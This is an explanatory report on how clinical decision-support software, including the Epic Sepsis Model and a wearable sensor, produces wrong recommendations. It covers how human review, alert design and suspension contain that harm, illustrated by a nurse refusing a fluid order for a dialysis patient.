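# Wrong recommendations from clinical and care decision-support AI, and how far advice-only design limits the harm

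## How decision-support software works and where a wrong recommendation can be stopped

Clinical decision-support software uses information about a patient to give a warning, a score or a suggestion to someone deciding on that patient's care. Some programs check a new prescription against the allergies in the record, some estimate which patients on a ward are likely to get worse, and some draft a list of possible diagnoses from a doctor's notes. Researchers built the first systems in the 1970s. By 2017 more than 90% of American hospitals and 80% of clinics had electronic health records with some form of decision support, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from PSNet, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

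The output can look sensible and still be wrong for the patient. An output that proposes an action, such as a drug, a test or an early discharge, is a *recommendation*. An alert that only reports a risk becomes a recommendation once a protocol attaches an action to it, such as a rule that nurses draw blood cultures whenever a score passes a certain level. Most of this software is *non-self-executing*, or *advice-only*, meaning it has no effect on the patient until a person acts on it. US and EU law define such software differently. How much the advice-only design protects the patient depends on where the error arises and what happens to the advice before it reaches the bedside.

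### Rules, scores and language models

The oldest kind of decision support runs on fixed rules written by people. For example, a rule might show a warning when a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. MYCIN, a well-known 1970s program, worked this way. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment*, MYCIN and its contemporaries faded from use because their rules did not cover every case and clinicians had to type in long lists of information that already existed elsewhere. Rules later moved inside the health record, and *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* reports that most systems are still rule-based.

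A predictive score comes from a statistical model built on the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. An algorithm finds the combination of age, vital signs and laboratory results that best separates the patients who had the outcome from those who did not. The model then calculates a probability for each new patient, and the software raises an alert if it is above a threshold the hospital has chosen. Developers often summarise such a model by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a ward also needs to know the model's *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, and its *specificity*,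 the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

Language models generate text from patterns in very large text collections. They can process a doctor's free-text notes, which rule-based systems mostly cannot, and *A roadmap for medical large language models* suggests using them in triage and diagnostic reasoning. Their errors are harder to spot than those of rule-based systems, where a faulty rule fails the same way every time and an analyst can find the line responsible. A language model can put one wrong dose in a fluent paragraph, with no repeated pattern or faulty line to find, and *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* warns that the models' responses may appear authoritative while being incomplete or incorrect.

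### From the record to the patient

An alert that proposes a blood pressure drug for a patient with chronic kidney disease starts with the patient's record, where staff have entered diagnoses, readings and current drugs. The model, which may be only a few rules, turns those entries into an output. The output then goes to a display, such as a pop-up or a line in a side panel that few people open. Many outputs get no further. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) counted 51 million alert events in the Mayo Clinic's hospitals over six months, and 92.7% of them were passive or never appeared on a screen. If a doctor reads the alert and agrees, they sign an order, which the software has often already filled in. A pharmacy then dispenses the drug, and the patient takes it.

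*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert of this kind in primary care. Doctors *overrode*, or decided against, more than half of the alerts. Most often they said they would first repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Even when they placed the order the software had prechecked, they signed it only about a third of the time. A few mistakes still got through. The researchers looked at eight prescriptions that doctors had later discontinued as errors, and in four of them the patient had pointed out the error. One patient had noticed that a visit summary listed a drug they had never taken.

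### Four sources of error

*One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "contextual errors" for outputs that appear appropriate on the medical record but are flawed because context is missing or misunderstood. These errors are hard to catch because a reviewer who compares the recommendation with the same record will usually find that the two agree. Four kinds of fault produce such errors, and they overlap somewhat.

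*Incomplete data* means that the record has a place for a fact, but the fact is missing, late or out of date. Suppose a woman takes a blood thinner that another hospital prescribed. The software doesn't find it on her medication list and suggests a painkiller that makes her more likely to bleed. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that ranks emergency patients for beds partly by their past diagnoses. If a patient's heart failure is on file only at a different institution, the algorithm gives that patient the same lower score as someone who never had heart failure. Such gaps are more common for poorer patients, who are more likely to receive care at several institutions and who get fewer diagnostic tests for some diseases.

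*Misclassification* means that a fact is recorded under the wrong label, or that the model has learned to predict the wrong thing. For example, if a man's chart still carries the code for a stroke that a scan later ruled out, the software recommends years of stroke-prevention drugs. Real charts contain many such errors. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) quotes a hospital clinician on patients whose itching, a side effect of opioids, was recorded long ago as an allergy, so a warning now appears with every new opioid order.

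Training a model on the wrong target is a subtler form of misclassification. A model needs recorded outcomes to learn from, but the outcome that matters is often not recorded, so developers train the model to predict a recorded substitute, called a *proxy label*. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) lists cost as a proxy for need and a documented diagnosis as a proxy for disease. If doctors have tested one group of patients less than another, the model learns to treat that group's missing diagnoses as good health. The usual performance figures will not reveal the problem, because developers calculate them against the same proxy.

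A model suffers from *poor generalisation* when it works on patients like those in its training data but fails on others. For example, a score built on adults flags a healthy toddler as critically ill because toddlers have faster pulses. *External validation* checks for this by testing the model on patients from places or times other than those it was built on. A model's average performance can hide its failure on some groups. Cross and colleagues describe models for detecting melanoma that learned mostly from images of light skin and did worse on darker skin. Software can also stop working well when clinical practice changes. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic and no change to the software, but Mayo had just ended universal masking, and the alert no longer matched what staff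 were doing.

An *uncaptured factor* is a fact that bears on the right decision but is missing from the data the system reads, usually because nobody records it in a form that software can use. For example, the software might recommend sending a frail man home when only the neighbours know that his wife, who lifts him out of bed, broke her wrist last week. *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) reports that life circumstances like this matter in roughly 40% to 50% of patient presentations. One of its examples is a patient with uncontrolled diabetes who injects insulin at home and is losing their sight. This patient needs a prefilled syringe rather than the more obvious remedy of extra insulin.

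Hospitals can capture some of this by asking patients. In a randomised trial by Weiner and colleagues covering 452 primary care visits, patients first answered seven questions about obstacles to their care. In one group, software showed the clinician these answers and warning signs from the record, such as missed appointments. Clinicians in that group worked 58% of the relevant circumstances into the care plan, compared with 50% in the control group. Some months later, the patients' problems were no more likely to have improved than those in the control group. Other considerations may never be recordable as data. Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, points out that software works only with what people can express as words, numbers and categories, while patients and families often act on values they could not express that way.

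### Three means of containment

*Bounded authority* is a fixed limit on what a system may do by itself, such as display a message, draft an order, call staff or prescribe from a short list. Tight limits are the norm. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to sort 8,532 registered trials of medical AI into four levels. At the lowest level, systems observe silently; at the second, they advise clinicians, who keep full authority; at the third, they send alerts or reorder work automatically; and at the highest, they change treatment without a person reviewing each decision. Only 184 trials, about 2%, reached the highest level, and 125 of those concerned blood glucose control in diabetes, where a sensor can measure the quantity the system is trying to keep steady. Registered trials don't show exactly what hospitals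 use, but such a small share is still informative. Limiting a system's authority caps the harm it can do on its own, but doesn't prevent harm when a person accepts a wrong recommendation without questioning it.

*Human review* is meant to deal with that. A person with the power to refuse checks the recommendation before it takes effect. For the review to be useful, the reviewer needs time and some knowledge that the software lacked. If the software didn't capture a relevant factor, learning about it usually means talking to the patient. Weiner and colleagues estimate that clinicians address 60% to 70% of relevant life circumstances. Nystrom writes that once software takes over a task, the human's job shifts to monitoring its output, and care can suffer if the person is too far removed from the work. Experiments that gave clinicians wrong advice have also found *automation bias*, the tendency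 to rely too much on a machine's suggestion.

The third means is interruption, and the word covers two different things: the software can halt the user, or people can halt the software.

An *interruptive alert* halts the user's work until they respond. A *hard stop* is an interruptive alert that the user cannot dismiss and continue with the order. Both guard against the clinician's mistakes, but when the alert itself is wrong, a hard stop removes the override that would have contained the error. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions a near hard stop that led to clinically important delays in treatment.

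Interruptive alerts also become less effective through *alert fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that were false or useless. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) cites a count of more than 2 million alerts in one month from the monitors on 66 intensive care beds, or 187 per patient per day. It also describes a teenager in hospital who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had told the ordering doctor to "just ignore the alerts". However, a high override rate does not prove that the advice was wrong. At the Mayo Clinic, the pop-up that contributed the most overrides asked staff to verify a new patient's home medications. Users overrode it 99% of the time, and the panel that reviewed it blamed its timing, because it appeared when doctors opened the list before the pharmacists had finished with it.

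In *suspension*, people silence, pause or switch off the system itself. It is the only one of these measures that stops a fault for every patient at once, but it tends to be slow. At the Boston hospital where Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 clinicians and managers, bedside staff could not retire a bad alert. Requests went through committees, some of which met monthly, and a change could take several months. The hospital's process was better before launch, when it ran new alerts silently for up to a month to collect data without showing them to clinicians.

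### The arithmetic of a rare condition

When a condition is rare, most of the alerts from even a fairly accurate system can be false. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it depends on prevalence, the share of all patients who have it:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

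If a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% screens 1,000 patients, of whom 30 have the condition, it flags 24 of the 30 and 97 (10%) of the 970 without it. Its positive predictive value is 24 ÷ 121, or about 20%, so about four alerts in five are wrong. On a ward where 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition, the same system would raise 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, and its positive predictive value would be 47%.

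If skilled staff review the alerts before treatment, they might act on only 10% of the false alerts and wrongly dismiss 10% of the true ones.

| Of 1,000 patients | If every alert led to treatment | With staff review |
|---|---|---|
| Do not have the condition, treated needlessly | 97 | about 10 |
| Have the condition, treated | 24 | 21 or 22 |
| Have the condition, not treated as a result of an alert | 6 | 8 or 9 |

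Review spares nearly 90 people a treatment they did not need, but staff also dismiss true alerts for two or three patients. If fatigue leads staff to dismiss half of the true alerts, they miss 12 patients. At five minutes per alert, reviewing all 121 takes about ten hours, eight of them spent on false alarms.

Review cannot help the six patients whom the system never flagged, because there is no recommendation to review. Ordinary care may still find them, unless staff have come to take the absence of an alert as reassurance. Doing something wrong because the system advised it is an *error of commission*, and failing to do something needed because the system did not prompt it is an *error of omission*. An approval step can block errors of commission because a person can refuse the recommendation. It does not prevent errors of omission, and it makes the 24 patients with true alerts wait until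 a person gets to them.

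## A sepsis alert for a patient on dialysis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that searches patients' data for signs of sepsis. In *AI enters the exam room*, published in Scientific American in February 2026, the journalist Hilke Schellmann described what followed one sepsis alert.

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. A sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's electronic system. The charge nurse, who supervises the shift's nurses, told Hart to take the woman to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, which was the protocol. When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that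 her kidneys could not cope with a large volume of fluid and that it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's own account of an event from "a few years ago". The hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case, and that it sees AI as a tool to support its staff's judgment, not supersede it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the alert's developer as unknown and cites only the magazine article. The article does not state whether the woman had sepsis or how she fared.

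### Why sepsis protocols call for fluids

In sepsis, blood pressure can fall so low that the organs no longer get enough blood. Extra fluid in the veins lets the heart pump more with each beat. The main international guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), suggests giving these patients at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours, which is 2.1 litres for a person who weighs 70 kilograms.

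The evidence for that number is fairly weak. According to *Fluids in sepsis*, a 2026 review, it comes from the average volume patients had received before they entered clinical trials. No trial has compared different starting volumes. The guideline panel therefore made the recommendation conditional, meaning that most patients should get the treatment but clinicians should consider each patient's circumstances. Prescott and colleagues add that conditional recommendations are less suitable for rigid performance targets. The American-European campaign's 30 millilitres per kilogram is a minimum, but the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine suggests "up to" that amount.

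Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, built a performance measure, SEP-1, around the number anyway. Hospitals use it to report whether patients with severe sepsis received the recommended care. The Quality Reporting Center (2015), through which a Medicare contractor answers hospitals' questions, confirmed that the measure made no exception for kidney failure. It also told hospitals that SEP-1 was "not a mandate for care" and that doctors should use their judgment. When a hospital later asked about a doctor who had documented kidney failure as the reason for giving no fluid, the Quality Reporting Center (2017) replied that there was still no exception, though Medicare did not expect hospitals to score 100%.

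ICD10monitor's *Important Update* says that since January 2022, a smaller volume has satisfied the measure if a physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant documents the reason for it. Later guidance from the Quality Reporting Center gives end-stage renal disease as an example. Some hospitals make the exception visible to clinicians. In *Sepsis Order Sets Updated*, Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital system, tells clinicians that the order screen will ask them to select a reason if they order less than the standard dose. A staff nurse cannot document the exception, however. Hart's account is undated, so it isn't clear which version of the rule was in force or how closely the protocol at St. Rose followed it.

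### Fluids when the kidneys have failed

Healthy kidneys turn surplus fluid into urine. Many people on long-term dialysis pass little or no urine, so the fluid stays in the body until a machine removes it. Meanwhile, it can leak into the lungs and make breathing difficult. *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit* (Yaxley, Lesser and Campbell, 2025) describes fluid overload as a constant danger for these patients and reports that ordinary dialysis can remove at most about a litre an hour. Unstable patients usually get a slower, continuous form, which removes about 150 millilitres an hour. At those rates, removing 2.1 litres would take about two hours by ordinary dialysis and 14 hours by the continuous form.

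Withholding fluid is also risky. Murali points out in *Fluid Administration in End-Stage Renal Disease for Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* that dialysis patients can look overloaded with fluid while having too little in their blood vessels. Prescott and colleagues cite a study of emergency patients in which those who did not get the full volume within three hours were more likely to die, including among patients with end-stage kidney disease. A 2025 meta-analysis by Ward, Kuttab and Badgett (abstract on IVTeam) found higher mortality among sepsis patients in general who received less than 20 millilitres per kilogram, though the certainty of the evidence was low.

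Eraky, Mokhtar and colleagues (2026), in *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation*, reviewed the studies of septic patients with kidney or heart failure. Most found that patients who received the full volume of fluid did neither better nor worse than those who received less, though a few suggested harm. The reviewers advise giving small amounts, checking the patient after each one, and starting vasopressors early. These drugs raise blood pressure mainly by narrowing the blood vessels.

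The best evidence for Hart's position comes from CLOVERS, an American trial of 1,563 patients whose blood pressure was still low after at least a litre of fluid. Researchers randomly assigned them to a restrictive strategy, with vasopressors first and little further fluid, or a liberal one, with more fluid first. Overall, similar numbers of patients died under each strategy. *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease* (Jorda, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) is a later analysis of the trial's patients with failing kidneys, including 89 on dialysis.

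| Died before discharge home, by day 90 | Restrictive fluids | Liberal fluids |
|---|---|---|
| All patients in the trial | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Patients on dialysis | 9 of 44 (20%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |

That is a large difference, but the group was small and the researchers chose to analyse it only after the trial had ended. Jorda and colleagues write that their results can only generate hypotheses and should not guide treatment. The trial also did not test whether to give these patients any fluid at all. Those with advanced kidney disease had already received about 1.8 litres on average before the comparison began, and the trial excluded anyone with signs of fluid overload.

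Hart therefore had good reason to object to a routine large infusion. Whether the woman should have had no fluid at all is less clear. Scientific American concludes that her kidneys "demanded the exact opposite" of what the alert led staff to do, which is a stronger claim than the studies support. A small first dose followed by another examination would also have been defensible. The doctor's choice of dopamine is open to question too. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* recommend norepinephrine over dopamine as the first drug for septic shock, and rate the evidence for this as high-certainty. The doctor may have had a reason that Hart's account leaves out.

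### How the alert became an instruction

The alert may well have been right. *Sepsis in end-stage renal disease patients* reports that dialysis patients are especially prone to bacterial infections, partly because of their catheters. Low blood pressure is also a typical sign of severe sepsis. But the alert may also have been false. Prescott and colleagues estimate that 10% to 30% of patients whom doctors first treat for sepsis turn out to have something other than a bacterial infection, and some sepsis models have proved much less accurate than their makers advertised.

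Even if the woman had sepsis, giving her fluids could still have been wrong. The protocol turned the flag into a recommendation to give fluids, and by Hart's account, nobody applied an exception for dialysis. Dialysis is easy to record, unlike many bedside observations, but perhaps nobody had entered it yet for a patient who had just arrived by ambulance. Or it may have been on file, and the protocol did not account for it. The hospital could fix the protocol by adding a question about dialysis, but if the record was incomplete, somebody would still need to look at the patient.

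Hospitals can also have the alert prompt a safer action. Prescott and colleagues describe a trial of 60,055 hospital patients in which an electronic alert prompted a nurse and a doctor to assess the patient and treat as needed. Together with staff training and feedback, the alerts reduced in-hospital deaths within 90 days by about 15%, including among patients who did not have sepsis. At St. Rose, by contrast, the instruction to give fluids seems to have come before a doctor had assessed the woman.

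Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from the hospital's central monitoring team were false positives. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every alert, which takes time away from patients already known to be at high risk. A positive predictive value of 50% is still good for this kind of alert. Kaiser responded that it tests its tools rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

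The software at St. Rose was advice-only and could not start an infusion. But the protocol specified a treatment and Hart's supervisor had told him to give it, so he could not simply dismiss the alert. To protect the patient as he saw it, he had to disobey that order. When he pointed out the catheter, the charge nurse cited the alert, although a sepsis flag does not show whether fluids are safe for a particular patient.

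Nurses may also not know who will be blamed if they follow bad advice or refuse good advice. In the AI Now Institute report *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park (2026) write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors. They cite a nurses' union press release and Schellmann's article for this, so their claim does not independently confirm Hart's account.

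The charge nurse was the first person who could have stopped the recommendation, but passed it on. Hart examined the patient and refused to give the fluids, which stopped it at least for a while. But the charge nurse could have asked someone else to give them, and Hart had no authority to order a different treatment. The doctor had that authority and settled the dispute, but became involved only by chance, after overhearing the argument. A rule that any bedside objection to a sepsis protocol goes straight to a doctor would have made this check more reliable.

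### The BioButton trial and what nurses see

Nurses at UC Davis Health in California had a different problem: their alerts often gave them too little information to act on. In 2023 the hospital began using the BioButton, a small sensor worn on the chest, with bone marrow transplant and cancer patients. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it in December 2022 for adults not in critical care (Fortune, 2024). Its maker, BioIntelliSense (2023), called the UC Davis programme "transformational", and its chief executive told Fortune that with AI, "I can see this crash coming before it happens".

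Melissa Beebe, a nurse on the unit and a union representative, told Scientific American that the alerts flagged changes in a patient's vital signs but gave few specifics, and that she often followed them up and found nothing. Before the launch, Beebe had asked the hospital's leaders for a formal discussion. Nurses wanted to know how the sensor would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to an alert, and she says the leaders had few clear answers.

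They did tell nurses that the device could help detect haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain) early, a particular risk for patients on this unit. Beebe objected that the early signs can include slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking up, while changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late. The sensor measured none of those early signs. Houston Methodist, which uses the same device, says it measures heart rate, breathing rate, skin temperature, sleep and activity. A patient in the early stages of a stroke might therefore set off no alert, which could lead to an error of omission.

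UC Davis stopped using the BioButton after about a year. Beebe says nurses noticed problems in the sickest patients much sooner than the device detected them. The hospital, in a more restrained statement, says it tried the sensor alongside its existing monitors and decided not to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. Using both was a sensible precaution because patients kept their usual monitoring while the hospital tested the new alerts.

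The result may not apply to every hospital. Sarah Pletcher of Houston Methodist told KFF Health News that remote monitoring like the BioButton's benefits both patients and nurses. Houston Methodist hoped the sensor would provide frequent readings while letting staff disturb patients less often. A device can be useful for that even if it rarely detects a crisis before an experienced nurse does.

Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied racial bias in medical algorithms, gave Scientific American a more general reason why such tools miss things. Most models analyse electronic records, and he said they "will never have access to all of the data that the provider has", such as how patients answer questions and how they walk. Beebe mentioned the look and feel of a patient's skin. A nurse can record that a patient is confused, but has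 to notice it first.

Observations like these can affect treatment. For patients with unstable septic shock, Prescott and colleagues allow doctors to start vasopressors at the same time as fluids. They write that doctors should identify this state by physical examination, from signs such as mottled skin, an ashen appearance and an altered mental state. A colleague reviewing the recommendation on a screen elsewhere in the hospital could miss all of these signs, as could the software.

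Nurses' impressions can be wrong too. Beebe and Mitchell both describe sensing that a patient was unwell before the monitors showed it, but neither says how often such a feeling was a false alarm.

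## The Epic sepsis model at different hospitals

Hart's account doesn't show how often the sepsis flags at his hospital were right, but researchers have measured the accuracy of another model, the Epic Sepsis Model, many times. Hundreds of hospitals use this model, which comes with the electronic records software of Epic Systems, an American company. Epic's records cover 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model's measured accuracy has ranged from no better than guessing to very good, depending on the hospital, the definition of sepsis and when in a patient's stay researchers took the score.

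### From a score to an alert

Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a score between 0 and 100 for each adult in the hospital, so a patient who stays a full day gets 96 scores. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues list the current version's inputs, which include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medications.

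If the alert threshold is 6, a patient with successive scores of 2, 4, 5 and 7 triggers an alert at the fourth score. The hospital chooses the threshold, who sees the alert and what they should do about it.

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, used a threshold of 6 for its inpatients, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. Karandeep Singh, a physician who led the system's committee on clinical AI, explained the threshold in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals*. The score in the model's first version was the percentage chance that the patient would develop sepsis in the next six hours. A threshold of 6 therefore meant that staff should check anyone with a risk of at least 6%. A threshold this low is reasonable for a condition that can kill within hours, as long as the scores are roughly right. The second version's scores no longer give a percentage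 risk, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

### The 2021 test of version 1

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Epic built it on data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

In June 2021, Singh and other Michigan researchers published a test of the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

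The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and caught 843. It raised 6,971 alerts, so its positive predictive value was 12% (843 ÷ 6,971). The other 6,128 alerts were false, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Most of those 843 patients were already getting prompt treatment. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed. That left nearly 700 patients whom the model missed and who did not receive antibiotics in time.

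Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quoted in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the researchers' set-up hypothetical and said they had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. It argued that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", while ward doctors and nurses need a higher one that produces fewer false positives. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

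The 183 patients are a fair point, although a hospital would have to weigh them against the work of checking the other 6,788. The argument about thresholds is weaker. A threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range and was the one Michigan used on its wards. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. Changing the threshold also would not have improved the AUROC of 0.63, which measures performance across all thresholds.

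Michigan was not an unusually bad site. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of version 1 of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single network. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other illnesses.

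### Flagging what doctors already suspected

Epic's figures differed from Michigan's largely because the two defined sepsis and its onset differently. No single test can confirm sepsis, so developers have to identify cases from medical records. Singh described how Epic did this for version 1 in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The company counted patients whom hospitals had billed as sepsis cases, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work.

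Both choices are proxy labels. Billing habits differ between hospitals and even between departments. The onset time is a more serious problem because it trains the model to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and Singh said "we know that clinicians miss sepsis". A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would count as healthy in the training data. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

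Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis in a feverish patient and orders antibiotics, and that order then raises the patient's score enough to trigger an alert. If the patient does have sepsis, a researcher who evaluates the model over the whole hospital stay will count the alert as a correct prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

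A later Michigan study, which the University of Michigan described in 2024, measured how the model's accuracy depended on the timing of its scores among 77,000 hospital patients. With scores from the entire stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Dutta and colleagues cite a still lower result from the same study, 47% (an AUROC of 0.47), for scores from before any sepsis treatment began.

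An alert that repeats the doctor's own suspicion does little direct harm, but it can make the model look accurate to managers who check its overall record. Doctors may also take the alert as independent evidence of sepsis when it partly reflects their own suspicion. The patients who most need an early warning are those nobody yet suspects of having sepsis, and version 1 offered almost no information about them.

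### The suspension of April 2020

Michigan had already switched the alerts off once when its researchers published their test. Three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first patient with COVID-19, nurses reported that sepsis alerts had increased beyond what they could keep up with, and the committee that Singh chaired suspended the alerts.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) gives this as an example of *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it later receives. The pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Feverish hospital patients with abnormal vital signs had quite often had a bacterial infection, but in April 2020 many of them had a virus that was absent from the training data.

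Other hospitals had a similar surge. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case:

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Sepsis alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

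The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so healthier patients stayed at home and sicker ones made up more of the total. But losing healthy patients cannot increase the number of alerts, which rose by 43%. The additional alerts must have come from patients who were sicker than usual or whose illness the model mistook for sepsis.

The count does not show whether the alerts were correct, because the researchers did not measure this. Finlayson and colleagues call the Michigan alerts spurious, and the nurses' reports are consistent with that, but some alerts could have been correct. Even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong treatment, since hospitals had designed their sepsis routines for bacterial infections.

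Michigan acted faster than the Boston hospital where a change to an alert could take several months. Nurses could report the problem, and the committee could act on it. Suspending the model also stopped its true alerts, but Michigan probably lost little because the model had been catching only about a third of sepsis cases. The hospital later turned version 1 back on and used it until installing version 2 in November 2024.

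### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic began work on version 2 of the model in February 2021, a few months before the critical Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree model, a long series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. Hospitals can tune it on their own past patients.

For version 2, Epic also changed the training target to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. A company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that Sepsis-3 did not exist when Epic developed the first model. That is consistent with the age of the training data, but the definition came out in 2016, two years before Epic released version 1.

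*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the new version. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
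|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Version 2 of the Epic sepsis model performed better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

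A model that ranks patients well by risk can still have a low share of correct alerts. The model's AUROC was the highest of the four at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon. In the analysis, 1.8% of MetroHealth patients had sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon, and a larger share of alerts tend to be false when a condition is rarer.

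The thresholds differ because patients who went on to develop sepsis got much lower scores at Michigan than at Emory. A threshold for 60% sensitivity is the score that 60% of patients with sepsis reached before it set in, which was 37 at Emory and 14 at Michigan.

The thresholds most likely differ because the hospitals see different kinds of sepsis. Sepsis is easier to spot in someone who arrives at the emergency department with pneumonia and falling blood pressure than in someone who develops it two weeks after a transplant, when their readings were already abnormal. Wong and colleagues argue that the model is probably better at detecting sepsis that starts outside the hospital, and the four thresholds rise in the same order as the share of cases that began in the emergency department. Four sites are too few to prove the connection, and local tuning may also have shifted the scores. Whatever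 the cause, a hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold would miss many more cases than Emory does, and would not know it without a local test.

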